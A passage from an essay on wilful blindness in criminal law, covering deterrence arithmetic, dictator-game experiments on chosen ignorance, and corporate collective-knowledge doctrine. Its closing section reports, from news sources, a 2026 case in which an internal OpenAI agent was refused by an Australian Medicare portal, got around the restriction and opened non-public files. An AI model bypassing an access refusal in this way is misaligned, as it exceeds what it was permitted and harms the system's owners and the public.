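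The calculation also does not show that Ed and Bill are equally to blame. When checking has a cost *c*, the minimum penalty needed for deterrence rises by *c/(pq)*. If opening the case costs Ed $200, the penalty rises by about $2,857, to $12,857. But in Yaffe's model, the same cost made Ed less culpable than Bill, because it gave him a slightly better reason not to look. A legislature that cared only about deterrence would therefore have to punish Ed more severely the better his reason was. The increase stops at about $14,286, when checking costs $300 and Ed would do as well to stay at home.

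Real couriers differ, however, and this gives some support to equal sentences. Suppose one of them thinks he has a 6 per cent chance of being caught. He would not carry drugs knowingly, since he would expect to lose $1,200 to earn $1,000. But if the penalty for ignorance is only $12,000, leaving the case shut is worth $496 to him and looking is worth $300, so he leaves it shut. If that penalty rises to $20,000, not looking is worth only $160, so he looks. With any gap between the two penalties, some people will still gain by not looking. But this argument would give Ed a longer sentence whether or not he deserves it, and anyone who thinks punishment should never exceed blame will reject it.

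Punishing deliberate ignorance also achieves little if the penalty for acting knowingly is too low to deter. A courier who puts his chance of being caught at 4 per cent would carry drugs even after seeing them, so persuading him to open the case would not stop him from delivering them.

The law could reduce what people lose by finding out, instead of punishing ignorance more severely. *The Shaping of Information Flow in Law and Life* (Allenbach and Zeckhauser 2026) uses the term "strategic information asceticism" for avoiding information because other people might act on it to one's disadvantage. One of its examples is a landlord who does not test a flat for lead because a positive result would force her to remove it. If the city paid half the cost of removal, it could halve the fine needed to make her test. Similarly, a $500 reward for couriers who found drugs and handed them in would reduce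 Ed's minimum penalty from $10,000 to $5,000. However, a smuggler might plant a small amount of drugs to collect the reward.

### Offenders who have never heard of the rule

A penalty can change Ed's choice only if he expects it. If he believes he cannot be guilty without looking, he will leave the case shut whatever the law is. The deterrence argument is therefore strongest for executives with lawyers, who are the most likely to know the law, and weaker for couriers recruited by strangers in bars.

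In *An Economic Analysis of Criminal Intent and Willful Blindness*, Parameswaran (2021, preliminary draft) models people who misjudge how much suspicion makes them guilty. He finds that their mistakes change the best rule little. But in his model the mistakes are scattered around the true threshold. If many people believed that ignorance is a complete defence, their mistakes would be much larger and all in the same direction.

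### Good reasons for not asking

People who know about the rule may respond by asking too many questions. Suppose the pain doctor earns $100 from a consultation and thinks that one patient in twenty is lying. If she prescribes for a liar without checking, there is a 1 per cent chance that a court will convict her and end a career she values at $1 million. Treating a patient on trust therefore carries an expected penalty of $500. If she questions everyone and turns the liars away, it costs her $20 a patient in time, and she still makes an average of $75. She will therefore question every patient, including the nineteen in twenty who are telling the truth.

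The law could excuse the doctor by accepting Hellman's view that some ignorance is justified. But she cannot be sure that a court will agree with her reasons. With these figures, she does better to question everyone if she thinks the chance that the court will disagree is more than one in twenty. Allenbach and Zeckhauser note more generally that people must often estimate how likely a court is to decide later that they should have found out.

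The *Global-Tech* requirement that a person believe the fact was highly probable should protect her, since one chance in twenty is not high. It will reassure her only if trial judges explain it clearly, and Simons found that they often do not. Honest patients are harmed most, because some of them will put up with the pain to avoid the questions.

Rules that require less knowledge for guilt lead still more people to check. Parameswaran considers strict liability, under which a person is guilty whatever he knew or suspected. People who overestimate their chance of being caught then investigate things that are not worth investigating or give up useful activities, while those who underestimate it do not investigate.

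### Strict liability and recklessness as alternatives

Hamdani's *Mens Rea and the Cost of Ignorance* is more favourable to strict liability. He argues that if conviction requires a guilty mind, ignorant people can do the prohibited thing without fear of punishment. This matters less where ignorance has other drawbacks. A dealer in second-hand watches has to examine his stock to price it, and may notice that a watch is stolen, whereas a bar owner loses nothing by not knowing a customer's age. Hamdani therefore expects strict liability to be most useful for parts of an offence where ignorance has almost no drawbacks, and he applies this to selling alcohol to minors.

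Ed also loses nothing by staying ignorant, so the argument seems to apply to him. But courts applying strict liability would also convict travellers who suspected nothing, and the penalties for drug smuggling are much heavier than a bar owner's fine. Parameswaran disputes Hamdani's claim that strict liability leads people to seek the right amount of information. He thinks it does so only if everyone makes the same estimate of the chance of being caught.

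Robbins and Sherrin favour making recklessness enough for conviction. This would remove Ed's reason to stay ignorant without convicting the unsuspecting traveller. It would also cover Carol, who put the chance of drugs at one in five and could not open her case, but the threat of punishment would deter her less than Ed. If the fee were $1,000 and the chance of being caught one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $50,000 to keep her at home. A deliberately ignorant courier can easily look, so a $10,000 penalty is enough to change what he does.

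Punishing recklessness would not make the doctrine unnecessary either, because someone whose suspicion falls just short of recklessness would still gain by not checking. Suppose a trip without drugs does 1,000 units of good and a trip with drugs does 4,000 units of harm. Travelling is worthwhile on balance if the chance of drugs is below 20 per cent, which Parameswaran would use as the threshold for recklessness.

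Suppose a courier thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that he is carrying drugs, and he has a free test that is right nine times in ten. If the test indicated drugs, his estimate would rise to about 61 per cent, and he ought to stay at home. A simple recklessness rule gives him no reason to take the test, since he is already below the threshold and the result could only cost him his fee.

Parameswaran's solution is to judge a person who takes the test by what he believes afterwards, and to treat a person who refuses it as though he had taken it and received bad news. In this example, anyone who refused the test and began with a suspicion above about 2.7 per cent would be over the threshold. A courier who began at 2 per cent would not, because bad news would raise his estimate only to about 16 per cent.

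This is a strong argument for having some rule about deliberate ignorance, but it doesn't support the rule American courts use. Parameswaran adds his version to offences that require recklessness, whereas the courts let deliberate ignorance substitute for knowledge. He thinks imputing knowledge may be appropriate if courts do it only where the person had a clear opportunity to get reliable information. Even then, he judges the rule by what is best for society overall and does not ask whether the ignorant person deserves the same punishment as one who knew.

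### When the courier is lying

So far we have assumed that Ed really left the case shut. But if nobody is watching, he can open it, find the drugs, carry them anyway and say that he never looked. A rule that excuses ignorance then also protects people who knew. The difficulty of proving knowledge gives courts a separate reason for the doctrine. Open Casebook's *United States v. Hale and Willful Blindness* describes the doctrine as a method of proving knowledge, meant to stop defendants from playing games.

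Suppose a courier knows he is carrying drugs, but jurors can be sure of this in only four out of ten such cases. If he has one chance in ten of being caught and the penalty is $20,000, his expected penalty is $800. That is less than his fee, so he carries the drugs. If jurors can also convict because he at least avoided finding out, and they then convict in eight out of ten cases, his expected penalty rises to $1,600. That is more than his fee, so the doctrine deters him even though he is not wilfully ignorant. This reason for the doctrine therefore doesn't show how blameworthy wilfully ignorant people are, and it would hold even if there were none.

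Avoidance also takes place partly in the defendant's mind, so prosecutors usually have to prove it by inference too. The U.S. Court of International Trade quotes a 1994 Fourth Circuit decision, *United States v. Whittington*, which held that the record need not contain direct evidence of deliberate avoidance if jurors could infer it. Jurors may infer avoidance from the same evidence that failed to prove knowledge, such as a large fee and an evasive employer. The defence lawyers' association NACDL complains that prosecutors usually ask for the deliberate-ignorance instruction when their evidence of knowledge is weak, without warning the defence, and that it invites jurors to convict for negligence or recklessness. If so, some of the extra convictions that deter liars will be convictions of careless people.

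Rakoff used the doctrine to answer the Justice Department's claim that it was hard to prove fraudulent intent by senior bankers, who were several levels removed from the staff assembling the securities. He pointed out that the banks had been filing reports of suspected mortgage fraud, and that the number of these reports rose twentyfold between 1998 and 2005. Prosecutors would still have to show that a particular executive knew of such warnings, since a report from a bank's compliance office does not prove what its chief executive suspected.

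Prosecutors would also have to bring the case. According to Rakoff, the FBI had more than 1,000 agents investigating financial fraud before 2001, but many of them moved to anti-terrorism work after the September 11 attacks. By about 2007, only 120 agents were reviewing more than 50,000 reports of mortgage fraud. When Rakoff wrote, prosecutors had not convicted any high-level executives over the financial crisis. If a banker stood to gain $1 million and had one chance in a thousand of being convicted, the minimum penalty needed to deter him, *G/q*, would have to be as bad for him as losing $1 billion. That is far worse than any sentence a court could impose for either deliberate ignorance or knowledge.

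## What experiments show about blame for chosen ignorance

The deterrence argument assumes that people will avoid the truth when ignorance gives them an excuse. Economists have tested this in laboratory experiments with small sums of money, and psychologists have studied how much people blame those who chose not to know.

### Whether people decline to look

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, adapted the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how much money he and a stranger will receive. As Spiekermann (2013) describes the design in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, the decider could take option A, which paid him $6 and the stranger $1, or option B, which paid each of them $5. When the screen showed all the payoffs, 74 per cent of deciders gave up a dollar and took B.

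In another version, deciders saw only what they themselves would earn. There was an even chance that the stranger's payoffs were the other way round, in which case option A was better for both players. Deciders could click a button to find out for free. Of the deciders, 44 per cent did not click, and 86 per cent of those took A.

In Yaffe's model, a decider who refuses the free click and takes A gives the stranger's interests at most a quarter of the weight he gives his own. The same limit applies to a decider who clicks, sees the conflict and takes A anyway.

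Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected that the button itself might explain the result. Clicking it takes a little effort and delays payment, and people tend to judge harmful omissions less harshly than harmful acts. They recruited 54 students, half of them deciders, and replaced the button with two folders, only one of which revealed the stranger's payoffs. Every decider had to open one folder, and not even the experimenters knew what each decider had chosen.

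| | Dana and colleagues | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Took the fair option when they saw all the payoffs | 74% | 78% |
| Chose not to look | 44% | 53% |
| Took A after choosing not to look | 86% | 100% |
| Took the fair option when interests conflicted but they could avoid knowing it | 37% | 22% |
| Took A after looking and finding a conflict | 25% | 60% |

The second experiment had only 27 deciders across all its versions, so it is weak evidence on its own, and the large gap in the last row is not statistically significant. The recipients had little trouble guessing why someone would open the uninformative folder. One wrote that "the decision will then be easier".

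Later researchers have repeated the game many times. In *Ignorance by choice*, a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) found that 40 per cent of participants avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they were given it. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) found that 1,492 of 3,332 people in 14 studies, or 45 per cent, stayed ignorant.

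The share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 per cent across those studies, and some of the variation comes from experimental details that have little to do with morals. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively, and fewer still when the information appeared unless they declined it. Some participants are probably inattentive rather than evasive. But people readily overcome a default of ignorance when it no longer gives them an excuse for a selfish choice, which suggests that many of the others stay ignorant deliberately. A few avoid learning the payoffs to hold themselves to a generous choice, though Grossman and Hua call this rare and fragile.

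The effect does not appear in every study. Lind, Nyborg and Pauls (2018), in *Save the planet or close your eyes?*, replaced the stranger with a charity that offsets carbon emissions and reported a result contrary to the original. Grossman and Hua also list null results from Norwegian samples, donations and settings that depend on trust. But there is also evidence from outside the laboratory. Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025), in *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance*, cite Raphael Epperson and Andreas Gerster's finding that people who avoid learning about farming practices eat more meat from intensive farms.

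Defaults influence behavior, and couriers do not open a stranger's suitcase by default. Jurors should therefore be slow to conclude from a closed suitcase alone that a courier decided not to open it.

### What they would have done if they had looked

These figures also bear on the test of what an ignorant person would have done if they had known the facts. Suppose that people who chose to look made the same choices they would have made if the experimenter had shown them the payoffs. Then the whole fall of 15.6 points comes from the 40 per cent who did not look, and about two in five of them (15.6 / 40 = 0.39) would have acted generously if they had received the information. The estimate is crude because it combines averages from many designs, but it is hard to explain away entirely.

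These people resemble Sarch's Jeff, so cases where the counterfactual test works badly seem to be common. Many participants evidently lack the steady values that would make the test and Yaffe's model give the same result.

*Deliberately ignoring inequality to avoid rejecting unfair offers* (Offer, Mischkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports a different pattern among people on the losing side of a bargain. Its 1,370 participants played a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so rejecting an unfair offer means giving up money to punish the proposer. Some participants were offered $1 without knowing whether the proposer had split $2 or $10, and could find out for free.

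In the version with uncertainty, 53 per cent chose not to find out whether their offer was unfair, and they rejected only 6 per cent of their offers. Those who looked rejected 39 per cent of the unfair offers. The overall rejection rate was 21 per cent, not significantly different from the rate among people who were given the information automatically. The researchers had expected ignorance to reduce punishment, but concluded that the people who would punish are the ones who choose to look.

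Jurors therefore cannot assume that someone who refused to look would have gone ahead had he known, or that he would have stopped. That depends on the person, and apparently on what he stood to lose by knowing.

### How other people judge them

In *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) added a third player to the dictator game, who saw the decider's choice and the resulting payoffs and could then punish the decider. When the outcome was unfair, third players punished deciders who had chosen ignorance less than those who had knowingly produced the same outcome. This is evidence against the equal-culpability thesis as a description of what people think.

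*Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?* reports that third parties punished ignorant deciders more than informed ones when the outcome was not unfair. They seem to have objected to the refusal to look even when it did no harm. Husak and Callender's offence of failing to inspect might therefore not seem strange to ordinary people, although it too would punish some people who did no harm.

Psychologists usually describe a wrongdoer to their participants and ask how much blame he deserves. Reviewing this work, Kirfel and colleagues conclude that people blame the wilfully ignorant less than those who act with full knowledge and significantly more than the unintentionally ignorant. In *Why Blame the Ostrich?*, Lara Kirfel and Ivar Hannikainen found that participants likewise rated defendants who knew about a crime as the most antisocial, followed by those who avoided knowing and then those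 who suspected nothing. In this study, chosen ignorance was incriminating only if the defendant suspected that he was involved in a crime, but the suspicion did not have to be reasonable or specific about what the crime was.

That supports Sarch and Lynch, who require suspicion, over Wieland, who does not. It also suggests that lay people do not share the courts' concern with a "high" probability.

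Kirfel and colleagues think that people draw three conclusions about someone who refuses to look. First, they suspect that he knew more than he admits. Even children judge that someone who turns down easily available information must already have it. Second, people think it more likely that he would have gone ahead if he had known. In an experiment by Kirfel, Xenia Bunk, Zultan and Gerstenberg, participants read about a chief executive who launched a harmful product without knowing about the harm. If he had chosen not to know, they thought it more likely that he would have launched it anyway. When the experimenters told them what he would have done, his choice not to know had less effect on how much they blamed him. Third, people draw conclusions about his character. Kirfel and Hannikainen's participants expected wilfully ignorant defendants to steal when given the chance to divide some money,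 and unsuspecting ones to share it equally.

The first of these conclusions complicates the comparison between Ed and Bill. If participants blame Ed partly because they suspect that he knew, their ratings overstate how much blame they think chosen ignorance deserves in itself, though they still rate it below knowledge. Drawing conclusions about character is a more serious problem in a courtroom, where jurors are supposed to convict a person for what he did, not because he seems like a thief.

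Ordinary people also consider costs and reasons when they assign blame. Katarina Kovacevic, Francesca Bonalumi and Christophe Heintz found that participants blamed a wilfully ignorant person less if the information would have been expensive to get. Participants also held ignorant people less responsible for the harm if they had shown that they wanted to know. Yaffe's model and Sarch's restricted thesis likewise reduce blame when checking is costly, and the findings fit Hellman's view that it matters why someone did not look.

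The review mostly compares wilfully ignorant people with people who knew and people who were ignorant without choosing it. These comparisons leave out people like Carol, who could not check, and the legal doctrine has to distinguish Ed from her. Kovacevic and colleagues come closest to testing this distinction, because an expensive check leaves a person nearly in Carol's position. Their result suggests that people would blame Carol less than Ed. On the available evidence, most people would probably blame Ed more than Carol but less than Bill.

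### Whether jurors could use a middle category

A lesser offence for people like Ed would give that ranking a place in the law, but there is some reason to doubt that jurors could apply it. In *Sorting Guilty Minds*, a 2011 article, Francis Shen and colleagues asked ordinary people to read short accounts of harmful acts and say how much punishment each deserved. The participants distinguished purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct well, but did not reliably separate knowing conduct from reckless conduct. If people cannot consistently tell Bill from Carol, they are unlikely to place Ed consistently between them.

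Those accounts were mainly about how sure a person was that he would cause harm. A later article by Matthew Ginther, Shen and colleagues, including Simons, *Decoding Guilty Minds*, studied judgements about facts, such as whether a briefcase contains drugs. Over six studies, Americans eligible for jury service applied the Model Penal Code's four grades largely as the Code assumes, with little or no training. This result is more relevant to deliberate ignorance, which almost always concerns a fact. Participants also tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment where legislatures and courts usually require knowledge.

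That last finding helps explain how people could rank Ed below Bill and still want to convict him. They may think he is bad enough to convict, though not as bad as someone who knew. If so, convictions under the present jury instructions are poor evidence that the public accepts the equal-culpability thesis. Robbins's proposal to require only recklessness would be closer to common opinion, as long as the sentence was also lower.

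A middle offence might also be easier to apply than the distinction between Bill and Carol, because it depends partly on something a person did. Jurors would have to decide whether Ed turned down a chance to look, not just whether he was 40 or 90 per cent sure. But they would get little help from everyday speech in keeping the categories apart. Kirfel and colleagues describe a 2018 hearing at which Mark Zuckerberg admitted that Facebook should have been aware that Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data. Senator Richard Blumenthal called this "in effect willful blindness", and then "heedless and reckless". The two men used the language of negligence, deliberate ignorance and recklessness for a single failure. Experiments with mock juries could show whether a clear instruction prevents this confusion. Simons wants this kind of testing before courts go on using the doctrine.

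### How much weight common judgement deserves

Experiments are the right way to find out how a jury instruction will work. They can show whether jurors confuse avoidance with carelessness, punish character, or assume the defendant knew what they know. There is already some sign of the last problem. Piotr Bystranowski found that the more widely known people think a rule is, the less they excuse someone for not knowing it, even when the ignorance is deliberate. A juror who thinks everyone knows what a stranger's $100 errand in Tijuana means may convict a courier who never thought about it.

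Surveys also bear on Child's complaint that a conviction for acting knowingly misdescribes what Ed did. If most people consider chosen ignorance less blameworthy than knowledge, the conviction will make them think worse of Ed than they would if they knew the facts. The evidence also counts against judges' claim that equal culpability is common sense, since ordinary people do not seem to agree.

The third parties in the experiment by Bartling and colleagues punished informed and ignorant deciders differently, although Yaffe's model finds the same disregard in both when looking is free. This does not show that the judges are wrong about Ed. The third parties may have made a mistake that deciders rely on. People avoid information partly because others will accept ignorance as an excuse, and a defender of the thesis can say that the law should not accept it as easily. Alternatively, the third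 parties may have been fair. They could not know what the decider was thinking, and if two in five of those who avoid the truth would have acted well on learning it, some leniency towards all of them is reasonable.

Testing more participants would not settle which explanation is right, because that depends on whether a person deserves credit for scruples he took care never to consult, and an experiment can only show how many people think he does. The count is still somewhat useful, because many philosophers defend their theories of blame partly by showing that they fit our considered judgements about cases like Patty's. If a theory conflicts with most people's judgements, its defenders need to explain why those people are mistaken. Yaffe could reply that people overlook that Ed turned down an easy chance to look, and participants who heard his argument might change their ratings.

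The sums in these games are also small. A decider who takes an extra dollar from a stranger commits no crime and risks no prison sentence, and nobody has hired him. These games don't show whether people would be as lenient towards a courier with a suitcase full of drugs, or an executive whose product injures his customers. The experiment with the chief executive suggests that the ranking holds when the harm is more serious, at least in a hypothetical case.

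## Organisations in which nobody chose the ignorance

Ed suspects the suitcase contains drugs, could open it to check, and carries it himself. In a company, one employee may have the suspicion, another may be able to check, and a third may do the act the law forbids. None of them need be deliberately ignorant in Sarch's sense, because each meets only part of the definition, but together they can do as much harm as one person who knew everything.

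Suppose it is a crime to knowingly certify that a car meets an emissions limit when it does not. An engineer in CarCo's test laboratory measures a new model's emissions at 180 units but does not know the limit. A clerk in the legal department, who knows that the limit is 150 but has not seen the measurement, signs the certificate.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

American courts usually attribute knowledge to a company when one of its employees has that knowledge. Under a rule called *respondeat superior*, a company answers for what an employee does and thinks if he is acting within the scope of his job and intends to benefit the company. Diamantis's *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (2019) explains that prosecutors must find a single employee who has all the knowledge the offence requires. Neither the engineer nor the clerk has it, so under this rule CarCo does not know that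 its certificate is false. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), an article by the American law firm Covington, describes a similar situation, in which a company makes a false statement to the government but neither employee involved does so knowingly.

Diamantis objects that the rule rewards companies for leaving information scattered. An audit helps a company prevent crimes, but it can also give someone the knowledge that turns a lawful act into a crime. Large companies hardly need to scatter information on purpose. When he wrote, each of the 75 largest American companies had more than 100,000 employees, and senior executives often know least about daily operations.

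Some courts have tried adding up what several employees know. Federal law required banks to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. The bank in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) had not reported a customer's withdrawals because the customer had used several cheques that exceeded the limit only when added together. The jury acquitted the individual employees. According to Diamantis, none of them knew both the rule and the totals. But the judge had told jurors that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all. The First Circuit upheld the bank's conviction.

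Most federal appeals courts have been unfriendly to this "collective knowledge" doctrine. The Fifth Circuit rejected it in *Chaney v. Dreyfus* (2010), and some scholars deny that even the First Circuit endorsed it. Another court warned that attributing every employee's knowledge to the employer "would likely paralyze a corporation".

Diamantis finds a further problem in how judges combine employees' knowledge. In his adapted version of the case, two tellers at different branches each pay $5,500 to the same customer, and a third employee knows the reporting rule. Combining what they know gives the bank three separate facts, but it does not know that it must file a report until somebody adds the two payments. The First Circuit in effect attributed the conclusion that a report was due to the bank as well. Without some limit, a company would be treated as knowing everything that follows from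 anything its employees know.

The equal-culpability thesis cannot justify convicting the bank in this example, because nobody there suspects anything and neither teller has reason to wonder what the customer did at the other branch. The bank is more like Dan, who never thought about drugs, than like Ed. To treat the bank as a knowing offender on the basis of blame, a court would need to ask why it did not combine what the two tellers knew.

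Diamantis illustrates this with a gas pipeline that explodes because the company ignored safety standards. The office staff knew the standards, and the field staff knew how the company was running the pipeline. The two groups might have failed to communicate because of a technical fault that nobody could have noticed, because executives thought a reporting system too expensive, or because an executive worried about prosecution closed a channel that used to work. The outcome under the single-employee rule is the same in all three cases.

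Diamantis thinks the executive who closed the channel makes the company's state of mind morally equivalent to knowledge. But the ordinary doctrine of wilful blindness probably does not apply to her, because she was trying to keep other people ignorant, not herself.

### A duty to inform others

The last chapter of *Criminally Ignorant* deals with this gap. Sarch holds that individuals have a duty to inform others as well as a duty to inquire, because a person can be culpable for preserving other people's ignorance as well as his own. He argues that when employees culpably keep colleagues ignorant, a court may attribute the missing knowledge to the company. To support this, he extends his theory of culpability to companies. He also defends corporate versions of some of his principles for ignorance that is not quite wilful.

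The argument extends the restricted thesis from individuals to companies. A company can act through one employee and block the information through another, and on Sarch's view the interference can make up for the first employee's lack of knowledge. This justifies the collective knowledge doctrine on the basis of blame but also limits it, because a court may not combine facts that different employees knew if those facts stayed apart by accident.

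Simon (2004), in *Wrongs of Ignorance and Ambiguity*, recounts a conversation from the Watergate scandal. Hugh Sloan, the treasurer of President Nixon's re-election committee, asked its finance chairman, Maurice Stans, why Gordon Liddy wanted $83,000. Liddy was planning the burglary of the Democratic Party's headquarters. Stans replied, "I do not want to know and you do not want to know." He was avoiding the knowledge himself and also discouraging Sloan from finding out. Sarch's duty to inform others is aimed at the second kind of avoidance.

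At CarCo, the chief executive's order did both as well. If a court treated his own ignorance as knowledge, the company would be guilty through him, since he acted for it, and nobody would have to add up what different employees knew. The order also told his advisers to avoid the engineers who might have informed them, so even if he had left the company the next day, his colleagues would have remained ignorant and he would have been culpable for it.

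Suppose instead that the chief executive suspects nothing, and the laboratory manager receives the engineer's report. The manager does not know the exact limit but suspects that the car exceeds it, and he puts the report in a drawer so that the clerk will sign. His most serious wrong is withholding the report from the clerk, who needed it. A prosecutor who called him deliberately ignorant, because he could have asked the clerk for the limit, would miss this.

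Yaffe's model helps explain why the manager can be as culpable as someone who knew. Forwarding the report would have taken him almost no effort, and it would have changed what CarCo did only if the car was over the limit. By withholding it, he showed that he preferred the sales to preventing the pollution, much as Ed preferred his fee. A person makes the same trade whether he avoids the information himself or keeps it from someone else who would act on it.

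The harder question is whether the manager's disregard is also CarCo's. If he hid the report to keep sales going, the company gained from his silence, and it seems fair to attribute his fault to it. If he hid it because he had botched an earlier test, he was deceiving the company for his own sake. American courts require that an employee intend to benefit the company, but they interpret this so loosely that CarCo may still be liable. An argument from equal culpability should not go that far, because it would then punish a company for its employee's disloyalty to it.

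The duty to inform others also needs the limits that Sarch sets on the duty to inquire. A junior engineer whose boss has threatened to fire her for talking to the legal department is like the landlord who fears his tenant. Her silence is weaker evidence of disregard for other people than the manager's is. An employee who receives hundreds of reports a week also cannot have a duty to forward every one that is slightly odd.

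### Organisations that reward not knowing

Managers often withhold bad news without being told to. Diamantis notes that well-trained middle managers learn what their superiors do not want to hear, and he cites the saying that bad news does not flow upstream. William Simon, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that a type of organisation he calls the "Ambivalent Bureaucracy" encourages deliberate ignorance and calculated ambiguity. His main example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

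In August 2001 an Enron executive, Sherron Watkins, wrote to the chief executive, Kenneth Lay, about improper accounting and self-dealing. The company asked its usual law firm, Vinson & Elkins, to investigate, although the firm had worked on some of the transactions. The lawyers decided not to "second guess" the accountants. They interviewed ten people, most of them senior. They concluded from documents that the board had reviewed the deals as required, but didn't ask board members how thorough the review had been. A board committee later found that the board's review had been cursory and that the scope of the lawyers' investigation had largely predetermined its result.

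Each group could therefore rely on another's approval. The lawyers deferred to the accountants and the board, while the board overestimated how carefully Enron's own officers were examining the deals. This division of work resembles the separation between CarCo's laboratory and its legal department, except that the lawyers in the Enron case, on William Simon's account, understood the accounting concerns. Their report set out the main objections under the heading "Bad Cosmetics", but they treated these as matters for the board to weigh, not as legal questions. Narrow instructions can look like an ordinary division of labour even when the people who accepted them already suspected what a wider inquiry would find.

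He also argues that companies need not work this way. Many successful businesses now treat ignorance and ambiguity as bad management. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, strengthened duties to inquire and to state things clearly. Lawyers resisted these changes more successfully than managers and accountants did.

### When no channel exists

CarCo might have no guilty manager. The laboratory stores its measurements in one database and the legal department keeps the limits in another. Different people built the two systems years ago, and nobody thought of linking them. Nobody chose the resulting ignorance. It is structural, since it comes from how the company divides work and information. Hormio's *Culpable Ignorance in a Collective Setting* examines how organisations' practices affect what their members know about the consequences of their actions.

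Sarch's principle does not apply here because nobody has culpably kept anyone ignorant. Diamantis might still say that CarCo knows. On his "functional" account, a company knows whatever any employee knows at work, and any conclusions not too distant from what its employees know. Distance depends on effort and obviousness. Effort is what it would take the company to set up a system that brought the facts together and put an employee in a position to draw the conclusion. Obviousness depends on how many similar companies already have such a system.

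Comparing 180 with 150 is easy once somebody has both numbers. If linking the databases is cheap, and nearly all other car makers automatically compare their test results with the limits, CarCo knows that its car is over the limit. If CarCo would have to rebuild all its computer systems, and few of its competitors have done so, it does not know. Diamantis insists that this test is stricter than asking what a reasonable company would have done, because the effort must be very small and a large majority of similar companies must have been able to draw the conclusion. Courts would need expert witnesses to establish both. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) proposes formal measures of corporate knowledge that could help courts judge this more exactly.

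Diamantis compares this with how jurors judge a doctor who denies noticing an obvious infection. They hear from other doctors how easy it was to notice, and may conclude that he must have known. The analogy is weaker than it looks. If the infection was easy to notice, the doctor probably did notice it, so the ease is evidence that he knew. In the CarCo case, everyone agrees that nobody compared the two numbers, so the ease of linking the databases shows only that the company could have known, as Jones could have by testing his gem.

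Relying on obviousness also lets an industry protect itself by being uniformly careless, because if no car maker links its databases, none of them counts as knowing. Diamantis points out that regulators can change industry practice, but the protection lasts until they do. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* makes a good case for giving companies better reasons to gather information, but it does not show that CarCo, with its two separate databases, is as blameworthy as a company whose staff knew the car was illegal.

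*The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* argues for a narrower rule, under which judges should let jurors add up employees' knowledge when a company's internal regulatory systems have become too weak to operate with the complexity the law requires. Under this rule, CarCo could be found guilty if the law required it to check test results against the limits, but not merely because another company was better organised.

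The table sets out whether CarCo would count as knowing that the car was over the limit.

| | One employee's knowledge | Adding up employees' knowledge, with inferences | Sarch | Diamantis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive forbids inquiry | Yes, if his own ignorance counts as knowledge | Yes | Yes, if his breach is culpable enough | Yes, if his own ignorance counts as knowledge |
| Manager holds back the report | Only if he knew or chose not to know | Yes | Yes, if his breach is culpable enough | Depends on cost and on other car makers |
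| No channel exists | No | Yes | No | Depends on cost and on other car makers |

### Leaving the structure in place after a warning

Suppose an auditor tells CarCo's operations director that test results never reach the people who sign the certificates. The director understands and does nothing. From then on, the separation is partly his choice, but what he has chosen to remain ignorant of depends on what the auditor told him. If the auditor also mentioned that the new model's figures looked high, the director suspects the fact that makes the certificate false, and he fits Sarch's definition if he deliberately leaves the figures unchecked.

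If the auditor mentioned only the missing link, the director may not suspect any particular car. Suppose CarCo files 200 certificates a year and he thinks each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being false. He has hardly any reason to doubt a given certificate, but the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, and his one decision affects all 200.

The number of certificates makes a large difference in Yaffe's model. Suppose the company's profit counts as the director's own, each certificate has a 1% chance of being false, a false certificate brings 1,000 units of profit and does 5,000 of harm, and linking the databases costs 500. With only one certificate at stake, a director could give other people's interests a weight of up to 1,000/5,000 + 500/(0.01 × 5,000), or 10.2, and still do nothing, so doing nothing would be no sign of disregard. With 200 certificates,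 the cost falls to 2.5 each and the limit to 0.2 + 2.5/(0.01 × 5,000), or 0.25, which is close to the limit of 0.2 for a director who knowingly filed a false certificate.

Leaving the structure alone after a clear warning can therefore be almost as culpable as knowledge, provided the repair is cheap and the company keeps repeating the risk. A criminal court would still have trouble convicting on that basis. Prosecutors normally bring charges over a particular false certificate, and a 1 per cent suspicion falls far short of the "high probability" that *Global-Tech* requires. An offence of failing to maintain a reporting channel would describe the director's fault better.

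American company law already treats warnings in a similar way. Shareholders can sue directors who failed to oversee the company, in what lawyers call a Caremark claim after a 1996 Delaware decision. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) explains that directors are liable only for bad faith, which judges infer from outward signs such as how central the risk was to the company, how clear its legal duties were, and how earlier warnings relate to the present problem. The claim is civil and concerns the directors' duties to the company, so shareholders do not have to show that the directors were as culpable as people who knew.

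### The Australian Medicare portal

A recent case shows how such questions can arise without evidence that anyone avoided the truth. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that when a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, refused the agent's request for information, the agent got around the restriction and opened non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

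Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay.

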